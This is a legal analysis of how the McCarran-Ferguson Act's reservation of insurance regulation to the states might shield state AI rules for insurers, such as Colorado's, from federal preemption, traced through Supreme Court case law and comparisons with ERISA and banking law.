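# Insurance's State Reservation and the Fragmentation of AI Governance in the United States

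## The question and the terms it turns on

In the United States, the states regulate insurance and the federal government mostly stays out. This arrangement rests on the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which leaves the regulation and taxation of insurance to the states and keeps most other federal statutes from unintentionally overriding state insurance laws. In the 2020s, many states have also written rules for artificial intelligence (AI), some for insurers only and some for businesses of many kinds. Federal politicians who want a single national policy have tried to stop or replace those rules. The two subjects overlap because insurers use AI to set prices and handle claims, and because state insurance regulators have a statutory protection that few other state regulators have.

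A car insurer in Colorado might set premiums with a vendor's predictive model that uses credit scores and driving data from customers' cars. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), which has applied to car insurers since October 2025, the company must keep an inventory of such models, have its board oversee them, and maintain a system to find and correct unfair discrimination by race. Each year an officer must sign a report on compliance. The insurer remains responsible for what its vendors supply. If it does not comply, the state can impose civil penalties, order it to stop the violation, or suspend or revoke its license.

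Suppose Congress passes a statute that bars states from enforcing any law that regulates AI, and the statute doesn't mention insurance. (Congress considered a ban of roughly this kind in 2025.) Would Colorado's rule survive? The ordinary law on conflicts between federal and state rules suggests that it would not. The McCarran-Ferguson Act suggests that it would, though how firmly depends on a few phrases.

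### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." Federal law therefore displaces state law where the two conflict, which is called preemption. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) divide preemption into express and implied forms in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress.

Preemption is express when Congress writes it into the statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Preemption is implied when courts infer it from a statute's structure and purpose. Sometimes they conclude that Congress has taken over a whole field. In 1941 the Supreme Court set aside a Pennsylvania law that made foreigners register with the state, because federal law already provided a complete registration system.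 In other cases, federal and state law conflict. If federal law banned avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state banned those with less than 8 percent, nobody could lawfully sell an avocado in that state, and the state law would yield. A state law also yields if it obstructs a federal purpose, even if a company could obey both laws. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court threw out a state-law claim that a car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint.

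In *Geier*, the Court held that the express preemption clause in the federal car-safety statute did not cover the claim, but that implied preemption still barred it. A state rule that falls outside the express preemption clause of a federal AI law could therefore still be preempted.

The imagined ban on state AI laws also has a weakness under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). The Court held that Congress may regulate individuals but may not issue orders to states, so courts must be able to read a preemption clause as giving private parties a right or placing a restriction on them. The airline clause meets this test because it gives carriers a federal right to do business free of state control over fares. The AI ban would also have to meet it, perhaps by giving firms a right to build and use AI without state interference. It is debatable whether a clause that only prohibits state laws would be enough.

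States get some help from a presumption that Congress does not mean to displace their traditional powers unless it makes that purpose clear. But as Adkins and colleagues show, the Supreme Court has invoked the presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision several federal appeals courts have refused to apply it to express preemption clauses. Colorado could not rely on it against such a clause in those courts.

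Congress can also limit preemption with a savings clause, which lists the state laws a federal statute leaves standing. Under the one in the federal boat-safety statute, a manufacturer that meets the federal standards can still be liable to an injured person under state law. Savings clauses often settle whether a federal standard works as a floor or as a ceiling. The federal law on electronic fund transfers is a floor, since a state may give consumers more protection than Congress did. The federal meat-inspection law is a ceiling, and under it the Court in 2012 struck down California slaughterhouse rules that companies could have followed alongside the federal ones. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) calls ceiling preemption "unitary federal choice." All fifty states can still regulate under a floor, but a ceiling leaves the decision to the federal government alone,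 so if it has set no standard, there is none. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues on such institutional grounds that floors and ceilings are not simple opposites, although both come from the same federal power.

A common kind of savings clause exempts generally applicable law, meaning law that covers conduct whether or not anyone used AI. That distinction divides the statute on which Colorado's regulation is based, the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021). One paragraph forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly by race, sex, religion and other traits in any insurance practice, including pricing. The next forbids them to do so through external data, algorithms or predictive models, under rules that the commissioner writes. A federal ban that exempted generally applicable law would probably leave the first paragraph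 in force but could still remove the second, and with it the inventories, testing and signed reports. Unfair discrimination would remain illegal in Colorado but would be harder for the state to detect.

### Why insurance reverses the order

The operative provision, section 1012(b) of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, provides that "No Act of Congress shall be construed to invalidate, impair ..." that a state has enacted "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance," unless the federal act "specifically relates to the business of insurance."

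Normally a state law gives way if the words of a federal statute cover it or if its effects obstruct the federal purpose, even if Congress never thought about that state law or its industry. Section 1012(b) requires courts to read even a broadly worded federal statute as leaving state insurance regulation in place, unless Congress aimed the statute at insurance. Otherwise the state law prevails in a conflict, which lawyers call reverse preemption. *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, calls the Act an "anti-preemption statute." The Justice Department's brief in *Humana v. Forsyth*, a Supreme Court case about health insurers, calls it "a special rule of statutory construction," which is perhaps more exact. The Act is a clear-statement rule, meaning that courts will find a certain effect in a federal statute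 only if Congress has spelled it out.

All of this is consistent with the Supremacy Clause, because state insurance law prevails at the direction of a federal statute, which Congress can change. In *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2024), the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate, calls the delegation to the states "contingent" because Congress can legislate for insurance whenever it makes plain that it is doing so.

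On the wording alone, the Colorado rule looks likely to survive a federal ban that never mentions insurance. The rule binds only insurers and concerns how they price and underwrite, and the ban does not specifically relate to their business. But the state could lose on any of the phrases in section 1012(b). A court might find that part of the rule regulates something other than the business of insurance, that the ban does not "impair" the rule in the relevant sense, or that the ban specifically relates to insurance without naming it. The tests the Supreme Court developed for these phrases in the decades after 1944 are less favorable to the states than the text alone suggests. The section also protects state insurance laws only from acts of Congress, so it does not save one that violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

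### Who regulates insurance

Each state has a chief insurance regulator, usually called the commissioner, who licenses companies, reviews their finances and polices how they treat customers. Colorado's commissioner is typical in having broad powers under a fairly short statute. In 2021 the legislature banned unfair discrimination through algorithms and left the commissioner to write the detailed rules, one type of insurance at a time, after meeting with insurers and consumer representatives. The commissioner may also investigate any insurer's use of a model, and insurers must cooperate.

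The NAIC brings together the chief insurance regulators of the states, the District of Columbia and five territories. It cannot legislate. Its influence comes from model laws and bulletins, which bind nobody until a state adopts them, as many do. By its own account, the NAIC proposed the bill that became the McCarran-Ferguson Act. In the years after 1945, its members drafted model rating laws under which an insurer's rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Regulators now apply the unfair discrimination standard to algorithms.

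Legislators have a separate organization, the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), made up largely of members of the state committees that handle insurance. It writes model acts too, and it defends state regulation in Washington. NCOIL often agrees with the NAIC, but the NAIC represents the regulators who enforce statutes rather than the legislators who vote on them.

The federal government plays a small role in insurance regulation. Congress created the Federal Insurance Office in the Treasury Department in 2010 to monitor the industry, advise the government and represent the country in international insurance talks. The office has no general power to supervise insurers and only a narrow power to preempt state measures that conflict with certain international agreements. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, federal antitrust law and the Federal Trade Commission Act apply to insurance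 to the extent that state law does not regulate it, so a state that stopped regulating would cede some authority to the federal government. States therefore have a continuing reason to keep their rules active, including their rules on AI.

### Sectors, models and the firms behind them

Insurance regulation is sectoral, meaning it covers one industry and whatever tools that industry uses. Horizontal regulation sets one body of rules for AI in every industry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classifies rules by subject matter, not by issuer, because a sectoral regulator can still write rules about AI itself. Of the 101 instruments it surveyed abroad, 25 governed a single sector. All 25 came from ten of the twenty jurisdictions, which suggests that governments either choose a sectoral approach or do without one, and seldom arrive at one gradually.

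Colorado now has both kinds. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, covers automated tools that influence important decisions in education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services. It is horizontal in design, though it reaches only these seven areas. The state attorney general enforces it. Insurers subject to the 2021 insurance statute automatically count as complying in their insurance practice, but not in their hiring. An insurer that used one model to price policies and screen job applicants would answer to the insurance commissioner for the pricing and to the attorney general for the screening.

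Such laws usually assign duties to developers, which build models, and deployers, which use them in their own business. In the car-insurance example, the vendor is the developer and the insurer is the deployer. An insurer that built its own model would be both. The scheme is harder to apply when a third firm is involved, such as when the vendor builds its pricing tool on a large language model from one of the big AI laboratories. The laboratory then supplies most of the tool's capability but may never have considered its use in car insurance.

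Large language models are the main example of general-purpose models, which buyers can put to many uses in many sectors. Under European Union law, as explained in *General-purpose AI models*, guidance from Germany's federal regulator the Bundesnetzagentur, such a model must show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its maker brings it to market. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that these systems make poor targets for regulation. Because they have no common purpose, a regulator who tries to control all of them at the source can target only technical properties, such as size or training computing power, which do not track the uses that cause concern. This is a good argument for regulating uses, as insurance commissioners do, but it leaves open who should deal with a flaw in the model itself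 that appears in insurance, banking and medicine at the same time.

### Conflict, duplication and gaps

People who complain of fragmented regulation can mean quite different things. *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, defines fragmentation as more than one federal agency working in the same broad area. By that measure nearly everything in American government is fragmented, and the label does not show that anything has gone wrong. GAO's *2015 Annual Report* (2015) counted at least 20 federal agencies involved in consumer product safety. Agency officials told the auditors that having many kinds of expertise could make oversight more thorough, but also that roles could become unclear and gaps could open. For AI it is more useful to reserve the word for three harms, conflict, duplication and gaps,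 each of which needs a different kind of proof.

Two rules conflict when a firm cannot obey both, or when obeying one defeats the purpose of the other. To show a conflict, a critic must identify two actual rules and a firm bound by both. Pointing to fifty different rules is not enough. If one state required insurers to estimate customers' race to test a model and a neighboring state forbade it, an insurer could still comply, at some expense, by running separate tests in each state. Complying state by state might be much harder for an AI laboratory that trains a single model for the whole country.

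Duplication means having to do the same thing twice for two authorities, and it is shown by counting forms, audits and hours. Legislators can often fix it by careful drafting. For example, under Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, a lender need not send a second notice if its federal credit notice already gives the customer what the state requires.

A gap is conduct that no authority can reach. It is the hardest of the three to prove, because someone has to trace a harm to its source and check every regulator who might have had power over it. The Colorado bill may contain a gap. Under the bill, a firm is not a developer if its component ends up inside a covered decision tool without the firm's actual knowledge. The laboratory behind the insurer's pricing tool might fall into that class and owe no documentation to anyone under the bill. This is only a possible gap, because the insurer remains answerable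 to the commissioner and older law on discrimination and defective products still applies.

Preemption can also create gaps if Congress removes state rules without replacing them. Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) make this argument for the NAIC in *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*, opposing proposals for a moratorium on state AI laws. They are advocates for state regulators, but they also insist that existing insurance law already applies to every decision, whether a person, an algorithm or a vendor made it, which partly undercuts their argument. If they are right, a moratorium that spared generally applicable law would leave the legal duties in place and mainly remove the tools for checking compliance. That would still be a serious loss, though a smaller one than leaving the market without rules.

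Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether the reservation of insurance to the states, or a similar arrangement in another sector, could protect state AI rules from federal preemption. The second, which arises whether or not state rules survive, is whether regulators who each see one industry can oversee general-purpose models coherently or will leave gaps in oversight.

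## 1944 to 2003: Congress leaves insurance to the states and the Supreme Court sets the limits

Congress wrote the McCarran-Ferguson Act in a hurry after the Supreme Court let a criminal antitrust case against a group of fire insurers go ahead, and it did not define the act's most important phrase, "the business of insurance."

### From *Paul v. Virginia* to the 1945 Act

Until 1944, insurance regulation was left to the states because the Supreme Court did not consider insurance commerce. The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts also read it as limiting state laws that burden such commerce, even where Congress has not acted. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Court upheld a Virginia statute on out-of-state insurers because it saw a policy as a local contract between two parties, not an article shipped from one state to another. On that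 view, the Commerce Clause did not restrain Virginia, and it seemed to give Congress no power over insurance either. The Court repeated this view for decades. In 1913, ruling on New York Life's challenge to a Montana tax, it said insurance contracts were "not commerce at all, neither state nor interstate."

The U.S. Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944). Federal prosecutors had indicted the association, its nearly 200 member companies and 27 individuals under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute. The members sold 90 percent of stock companies' fire insurance in six southern states. According to the indictment, they fixed premiums and agents' commissions, cut outside companies off from reinsurance, dropped agents who also represented outsiders, and threatened to boycott customers who bought elsewhere. The defendants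 did not deny that the Sherman Act forbids such conduct but argued that fire insurance was not commerce, and the trial court agreed.

In United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association (1944), the Supreme Court ruled four to three that insurance sold across state lines was interstate commerce, which Congress could regulate. Justice Black pointed to the industry's size, with assets roughly equal to the value of all the country's farmland and farm buildings, and to the flow of its money across state lines. Between 1931 and 1941, local agents in the six states in the case collected $488 million in fire premiums and sent most of it to home offices elsewhere, and $215 million came back to pay losses. Black reasoned that the older cases did not bind the Court because they had all tested state laws when Congress had left insurance alone, so a ruling against the state would have left insurers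 with no regulator. He considered a rule devised to uphold state power a poor guide to the limits of federal power.

Thirty-five states, including Colorado, had filed briefs supporting the insurers. The defense argued that competition ruined insurers and their customers, that state regulation rested on this belief, and that the Sherman Act would destroy much of that regulation. Black thought the fear was exaggerated, because few states let companies fix rates without supervision and none authorized boycotts. He wrote that Congress could exempt insurance if it needed an exemption. Chief Justice Stone, in dissent, accepted that Congress could regulate much of what insurers did, but denied that it had done so in the Sherman Act, given how long every branch of government had relied on the older reading.

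The House had passed a bill to exempt insurance from antitrust law before the ruling came out, but the bill died in the Senate. The McCarran-Ferguson Act followed in March 1945, nine months after the decision. It suspended the antitrust statutes for insurers until 1948, and from then on exempted only the business that a state regulated. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Regulation of Insurance* (2023), boycotts and coercion remained subject to the Sherman Act throughout, so Congress did not excuse the worst of what the indictment had alleged. The federal statutes on union organizing and on wages and hours also still apply to insurers in full. In 2021 Congress withdrew most of the antitrust exemption from health insurance, although health insurers may still pool historical loss data and develop standard policy forms together. The NAIC opposed the change as redundant.

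Section 1012(b) has two clauses. The first is the anti-preemption clause. The second, which begins with "Provided," governs antitrust and allows insurers some conduct that would be illegal in other industries. Much of the confusion in later commentary comes from reading cases about the antitrust clause as if they interpreted the anti-preemption clause.

Under the anti-preemption clause, a state law prevails over a federal one if four conditions are met: the federal law is an act of Congress, it does not specifically relate to the business of insurance, the state enacted its own law for the purpose of regulating that business, and the federal act would invalidate, impair or supersede the state law. Court opinions usually list only the last three, since in most cases nobody doubts that a federal statute is involved.

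### Whether there is an act of Congress

The question matters because a state insurance law can also collide with the Constitution itself, or with the president's conduct of foreign policy.

After *South-Eastern Underwriters* held that insurance could be interstate commerce, an out-of-state company could challenge a state tax or regulation under the Commerce Clause as a burden on that commerce, without pointing to any federal statute. Congress addressed this in the first section of the 1945 Act, which provides that Congress's silence "shall not be construed to impose any barrier" to state regulation or taxation of insurance. In *Prudential v. Benjamin* (1946), the Court accordingly upheld a South Carolina tax on premiums that only out-of-state insurers had to pay.

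The Supreme Court described the states' power over insurance most broadly in *Western and Southern Life Insurance v. State Board of Equalization* (1981). California charged an extra tax to insurers from any state that taxed California's insurers more heavily than California taxed theirs, and an Ohio company sued. The Court upheld the tax, holding that Congress had "removed all Commerce Clause limitations" on the states' power to regulate and tax the business of insurance. Sullivan & Cromwell quotes this passage in its advice to state legislators. In other industries, a company can ask a court to strike down a state rule whose burdens on interstate commerce clearly outweigh its local benefits. The firm expects federal lawyers to make that argument against state AI laws, but it should fail against a true insurance law.

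Congress could waive this limit because the Commerce Clause gives Congress power over interstate commerce, but it cannot waive the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance v. Ward* (1985), out-of-state insurers challenged an Alabama tax much like South Carolina's. They paid 3 or 4 percent of their premiums, while Alabama companies paid 1 percent. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 ruled out a Commerce Clause challenge, but the Court still ruled against Alabama, five to four, because favoring local firms over their competitors was not a legitimate purpose under the Equal Protection Clause.

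Foreign policy also limits the states' power over insurance. A 1999 California law required insurers in the state to publish details of policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and heirs could find unpaid claims. An insurer that refused could lose its license. The Clinton administration had meanwhile agreed with Germany to route such claims through a German foundation and an international commission, and it preferred negotiation to compulsion. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down the California law by five to four because it interfered with the president's policy. California invoked the McCarran-Ferguson Act, but the Court read the Act as a rule about domestic commercial legislation by Congress that did not apply to a president's dealings with foreign governments.

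Under *Garamendi*, state insurance law can be overridden where a subject becomes a matter of diplomacy. The decision rested on executive agreements with other countries and a long practice of settling wartime claims through them, so it does not mean that a president can set aside state insurance law just by announcing a policy.

### Whether the federal act specifically relates to insurance

A 1916 federal statute lets national banks in small towns sell insurance, but Florida barred them from selling most kinds. When Barnett Bank bought a licensed insurance agency in a small Florida town, the state insurance commissioner ordered the agency to stop selling the prohibited policies, and the bank sued. The lower courts ruled for Florida. The trial court reasoned that the federal permission would ordinarily have overridden the state ban, but that the McCarran-Ferguson Act protected the ban.

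The U.S. Supreme Court reversed unanimously in *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996). Justice Breyer reasoned that a statute giving banks the power to act as insurance agents, on stated terms, specifically relates to the business of insurance. Congress did not have to mention state law, say that it meant to preempt it, or cite the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which passed 29 years after the statute. On Breyer's reading, the Act mainly protects state insurance law from accidental preemption, as when Congress describes an activity in broad terms and insurance happens to be part of it.

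The states thus have less protection than some of their own descriptions suggest. According to the NAIC's summary, a bill must both mention insurance and affirmatively state that it applies to insurance. *Barnett* supports the first requirement, but the Court did not impose the second, since the 1916 statute simply gave banks the power to sell policies. A general statute that lists insurance among a dozen industries is harder to classify than one that is about insurance or never mentions it. Breyer's concern with accidental intrusion on state law would favor the federal side in that case, because Congress had evidently considered insurance when it listed the industry.

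### Whether the state law regulates the business of insurance

The Supreme Court first interpreted this phrase in *SEC v. National Securities, Inc.* (1969), a case about shareholders. National Securities controlled one life insurer, bought control of another, Producers Life, and asked Producers' 14,000 shareholders to approve a merger of the two. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces federal securities law, alleged that the mailings to shareholders were misleading, in part because they did not reveal that the merged company would take on part of the cost of the takeover. Arizona's insurance director found the merger fair to shareholders and approved it. The SEC asked a federal court to unwind the merger, and the companies argued that this would supersede Arizona's insurance law.

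Justice Marshall's opinion distinguished the business of insurance from the business of insurance companies, much of which federal law may govern freely. The Act protects state laws about the relationship between an insurer and its policyholders. Marshall wrote that this covers setting rates, selling and advertising policies, licensing companies and agents, and the types of policy an insurer may offer, along with their reliability, interpretation and enforcement. It also covers other activities closely tied to whether an insurer can be relied on to pay. Arizona's rule on fairness to shareholders fell outside this protection because it was securities regulation, and Marshall considered the fact that it applied only to insurers a matter of form.

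The same Arizona statute also required the director to check that a merger would not weaken the security of policyholders, and Marshall agreed that this provision regulated the business of insurance. Courts must therefore examine each provision separately, because one state statute can contain both protected and unprotected rules. The SEC still won because its remedy barely affected the protected provision, since Arizona had permitted the merger but had not ordered it.

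Two health insurance cases under the antitrust clause then produced the best-known test of the phrase "business of insurance." In *Group Life and Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979), Blue Shield of Texas sold policies that let members buy prescription drugs for $2 at participating pharmacies. A participating pharmacy kept the $2 and received from Blue Shield only what it had paid for the drug. Independent pharmacies that could not afford those terms sued, alleging that Blue Shield and the participating pharmacies had fixed prices. By five to four, the Court held that the pharmacy agreements were not the business of insurance and so were not exempt from antitrust law. The agreements lowered the insurer's costs, but they did not spread risk, and they were made with pharmacies rather than policyholders.

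In *Union Labor Life Insurance v. Pireno* (1982), an insurer asked a committee of New York chiropractors whether other chiropractors' treatments and fees were reasonable before it paid claims. A chiropractor whose bills the committee had reviewed sued, alleging a conspiracy to fix prices. As in *Royal Drug*, the Court ruled against the insurer. It drew three factors from that earlier case: whether the practice transfers or spreads a policyholder's risk, whether it is an integral part of the relationship between insurer and insured, and whether it is limited to entities within the insurance industry. No single factor is decisive.

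A narrow reading made sense in both cases because the question was whether private companies could do together what antitrust law forbids to everyone else, and courts read such exemptions strictly. Neither case involved a conflict between state and federal law.

That conflict reached the Supreme Court in *United States Department of Treasury v. Fabe* (1993). According to the opinion, published on FindLaw, an Ohio court declared the American Druggists' Insurance Company insolvent in 1986 and appointed the state's insurance superintendent to liquidate it. The federal government claimed more than $10.7 million on bonds the company had issued. A federal statute gives the United States first priority when a debtor is insolvent, but Ohio's insurance code ranked government claims fifth, behind liquidation costs, employees' wages, policyholders and general creditors.

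The *Pireno* factors settled little in the lower courts. The trial court applied them and ruled for the United States. On appeal, the majority found that Ohio's ranking met all three because it spread the risk that an insurer might fail, kept policies reliable and steered scarce money to policyholders. A dissenting judge found that it met none of them. He reasoned that risk passes when the parties sign the policy and that a liquidation divides what is left among creditors of every kind.

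Justice Blackmun, writing for five justices, thought that the government was relying on the wrong clause. The antitrust clause exempts "the business of insurance" itself, while the anti-preemption clause protects any law enacted "for the purpose of regulating the business of insurance." The second category is wider, and treating the two as equal would ignore words in the statute. A state law falls within the wider category if its aim is to adjust, manage or control the insurance business. Ohio's ranking had that aim to the extent that it ensured policyholders were paid, because an insurer performs its contract by paying claims. Blackmun added that performing a policy would satisfy the *Pireno* factors anyway.

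He also limited the phrase, because almost any rule that strengthens an insurer's finances helps policyholders in the end, and a reading that broad would have no boundary. The Court therefore upheld only part of the Ohio statute. The state could put policyholders ahead of the United States, and also the costs of administration, because a liquidation cannot begin unless they are paid. It could not do the same for employees and general creditors, whose connection to the aim of insurance was too tenuous. Four justices dissented.

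Current commentary often overlooks this difference between the clauses. *Trump's AI Order and McCarran Ferguson*, published on JD Supra by lawyers at Eversheds Sutherland, treats the three *Pireno* factors as conditions for reverse preemption. It concludes that state AI rules could be open to federal challenge where insurers use the technology for what it calls non-core functions, including marketing, fraud detection, loss prevention, data processing, procurement and human resources.

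After *Fabe* this cannot be quite right, because the *Pireno* factors describe a company's practice, whereas the anti-preemption clause concerns the purpose of a state's law. The Court drew the same distinction in *Kentucky Association of Health Plans v. Miller* (2003), when it stopped using the factors to decide which state laws survive the federal statute on employer benefit plans, explaining that judges had developed them to classify private conduct, not state laws.

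The choice of test changes some results. Under *Pireno*'s third factor, an insurer's contract with an outside software vendor looks doubtful as part of the business of insurance, like the pharmacy contracts. Under *Fabe*, a state rule on how the insurer may use that software to set premiums focuses on the policyholder, whoever made the software. Software that flags claims as fraudulent helps decide which claims the insurer pays, so a rule about it concerns the performance of the policy. Marketing fits the firm's list only partly, at best, since Marshall put the selling and advertising of policies inside the business of insurance in 1969.

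The lawyers have a stronger argument about human resources. A state rule about how an insurer screens job applicants protects the applicants, and its connection to policyholders is about as weak as that of the wage claims in *Fabe*. A procurement rule could go either way, depending on whether it protects customers from bad models or protects someone else, such as competing vendors. The lawyers' broader warning also holds, because a commissioner who writes a single rule for every use of AI inside an insurance company risks having a court uphold only part of it, as the Supreme Court did with Ohio's statute in *Fabe*.

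### Whether the federal act would invalidate, impair or supersede the state law

Even a true insurance law does not block a federal act that does it no relevant harm. The leading authority on what counts as harm is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Humana Inc. v. Forsyth* (1999). A Humana company in Nevada sold group health policies that paid 80 percent of a hospital bill above the deductible and left the patient to pay 20 percent. A hospital that Humana also owned secretly gave the insurer large discounts, which the insurer did not pass on to patients. On a $5,000 bill, for instance, the insurer might pay $550 while the patient still paid $1,000, or 65 percent of what the hospital received. A 20 percent share would have been $310.

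Nevada settled with Humana for a fine of $50,000. Patients then sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a federal law that lets victims of a pattern of fraud recover three times their losses. Nobody thought RICO specifically related to insurance. Humana argued that such heavy federal damages would impair Nevada's own system of remedies.

Justice Ginsburg defined "invalidate" as making a law ineffective, generally without replacing it, and "supersede" as displacing a law with a substitute. RICO did neither to Nevada's law. (A federal law that banned state AI laws without setting its own standard would closely fit the definition of "invalidate.") Each side offered an extreme reading of the third verb, "impair." Humana argued that Congress had withdrawn from the whole field of insurance unless it expressly said otherwise. The patients argued that "impair" added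 nothing to the other two verbs, so only a direct conflict would count.

The Court rejected both readings. If Congress had wanted to leave the field, it could have written that no federal statute applies to insurance unless the statute specifically provides for it, but it did not. Under Humana's reading, any additional federal burden would impair state law, so ordinary federal taxes would impair the state taxes on insurers that the same sentence of the Act protects. The patients' reading was inconsistent with the dictionary definition of "impair," which is to weaken. Ginsburg adopted a middle rule, citing a brief by the NAIC. Federal law applies if it does not directly conflict with state regulation, frustrate a declared state policy or interfere with the state's administrative regime.

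The RICO suit could proceed because it helped enforce a policy that Nevada already had. The state prohibited the alleged fraud and let victims sue for it. Its usual cap on punitive damages did not apply to insurers that acted in bad faith, so a Nevada jury could award more than RICO's triple damages.

Under this rule, much depends on what the state has said. A state that has merely left a practice alone has no declared policy for federal law to frustrate, and a state that forbids the same conduct as federal law will usually find the federal remedy helpful. The protection is strongest where federal law would undo a deliberate state choice, whether that choice is to restrict insurers or to permit a practice.

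### Credit scoring and *Ojo v. Farmers*

Patrick Ojo, a Black homeowner in Texas, had never made a claim on his home insurance when Farmers raised his premium by 9 percent. He alleged that the increase occurred because the company's automated credit-scoring system had found unfavorable information about him. He sued under the Fair Housing Act, a federal civil rights statute of 1968, on behalf of himself and other minority customers, arguing that undisclosed factors in the system raised premiums disproportionately for minorities. He claimed disparate impact, meaning that a practice that is neutral on its face falls more heavily on one group without sufficient justification. He did not allege that Farmers meant to discriminate.

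In *Ojo v. Farmers Group, Inc.* (2010), an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit held as a first step that the Fair Housing Act covers the pricing of home insurance. The statute prohibits making a home unavailable because of race and discriminating in services connected with its sale. Mortgage lenders require insurance, so a person who cannot get a policy may not be able to buy a home. The court reached this reading of the statute by deferring to a Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) regulation that mentions homeowner's insurance. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine that called for such deference to agencies in 2024 but left earlier decisions in place.

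The judges then applied the McCarran-Ferguson Act to Ojo's suit. They did not exempt civil rights statutes passed after 1945, since the words "No Act of Congress" contain no such exception. Both sides accepted that the Fair Housing Act does not specifically relate to insurance and that the Texas provisions regulate it, so the remaining question was whether the federal suit would impair Texas law. It would if Texas law permitted credit scores that had a disparate impact. If Texas law prohibited them, the suit would complement it and could go ahead. The judges could not tell which was true, so they asked the Texas Supreme Court.

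In May 2011, the Texas Supreme Court held in *Ojo v. Farmers Group, Inc.* that the Texas Insurance Code does not prohibit credit scoring that has a racially disparate impact. The code forbids rates that differ because of race and allows insurers to use credit scores that do not rely on it. Ojo pointed out that federal courts had read similar words in civil rights statutes to cover disparate impact. The court replied that the state legislature knew how to prohibit disparate impact, because it had done so expressly in the Labor Code but not in the Insurance Code.

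The history supported the same conclusion. When the legislature authorized credit scoring in 2003, opponents warned that it would hurt minorities, and legislators ordered the insurance commissioner to study the question. He reported that the tenth of policyholders with the worst scores typically had claims 1.5 to 2 times as high as those of the tenth with the best, even after allowing for other rating factors, and that the scores had a disproportionate effect by race. He believed he had no authority to stop a practice that was actuarially sound and not intentionally discriminatory. Two bills to ban credit scoring died in committee in 2005. The justices concluded that the legislature had known of the racial effect and had chosen not to forbid it.

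Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, that ended the federal claim. The federal statute would otherwise have let Ojo challenge the results of an automated scoring system, but it did not apply because his state had decided to allow the system. The suit could have continued in a state that prohibited the same effects. Homeowners' federal protection against a pricing algorithm therefore depends on their own state's insurance code.

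The outcome depends on whether the court finds such a state choice. In an earlier suit, customers alleged that Allstate used credit scoring to steer people who were not white into more expensive policies. The trial court refused to dismiss their civil rights claims on McCarran-Ferguson Act grounds. The Fifth Circuit agreed in 2003 because Allstate had not identified a state law or declared policy that the claims would frustrate.

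The Texas justices noticed something odd in Ojo's position but did not resolve it because nobody had asked them to. His claim required the Fair Housing Act to cover insurance pricing, yet Texas law could displace the act only if the act did not specifically relate to insurance. *Barnett* helps explain how both could be true. A statute can cover insurance through general words about housing and services without specifically relating to it, and Congress wrote the rule for such statutes. HUD's regulation did mention insurance, but nobody in the case argued that an agency could supply the specific reference that Congress had left out. Congress could add that reference at any time by amending the act.

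## 1974 to 2026: how other sectors divide power between Washington and the states

Congress has partly left several fields besides insurance to the states. State boards license doctors, state commissions set household electricity rates, and state consumer laws apply to federally chartered banks. Federal statutes acknowledge these arrangements, but most of the clauses that do so limit only the statute in which they appear. Section 1012(b) limits every act of Congress that does not specifically relate to insurance, including acts passed after 1945. This difference would matter a great deal if Congress passed a general law overriding state AI rules.

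### Clauses that limit only their own statute

The closest parallel to the insurance provision is in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs most private employers' pension and health plans. ERISA supersedes all state laws that relate to an employee benefit plan, but its saving clause exempts state laws that regulate insurance, banking or securities. The deemer clause forbids states to treat a benefit plan as an insurer in order to regulate it.

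A state's power over employer health coverage depends on who pays the claims. If an employer buys a group policy, the state can regulate the insurer and therefore the coverage. If the plan is self-funded, meaning the employer pays workers' medical bills from its own funds, the state cannot regulate the coverage. In *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990), a self-funded plan had paid for treatment after a car accident and sought repayment from the patient's legal settlement. Pennsylvania law prohibited such recoveries, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that ERISA preempted the law as applied to that plan.

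The saving clause would not protect any state from a federal AI statute, because it limits only ERISA. Under another subsection, ERISA does not impair other federal laws, which would include a ban on state AI rules. An insurance commissioner whose AI rule covered insured employer plans would therefore need both the saving clause, to protect the rule from ERISA, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act, to protect it from the ban. State banking and securities regulators also benefit from the saving clause, but they have no equivalent of the McCarran-Ferguson Act.

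Banking law protects state authority less than it appears to. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks, and before the 2008 financial crisis it claimed broad power to exempt them from state consumer laws. Congress narrowed that power in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Under the U.S. Code's *State law preemption standards for national banks and subsidiaries clarified*, a state consumer financial law is preempted "only if" it discriminates against national banks, prevents or significantly interferes with the exercise of their powers (the *Barnett Bank* test), or is preempted by another federal law. A federal AI statute that preempted state lending rules would automatically meet the third condition.

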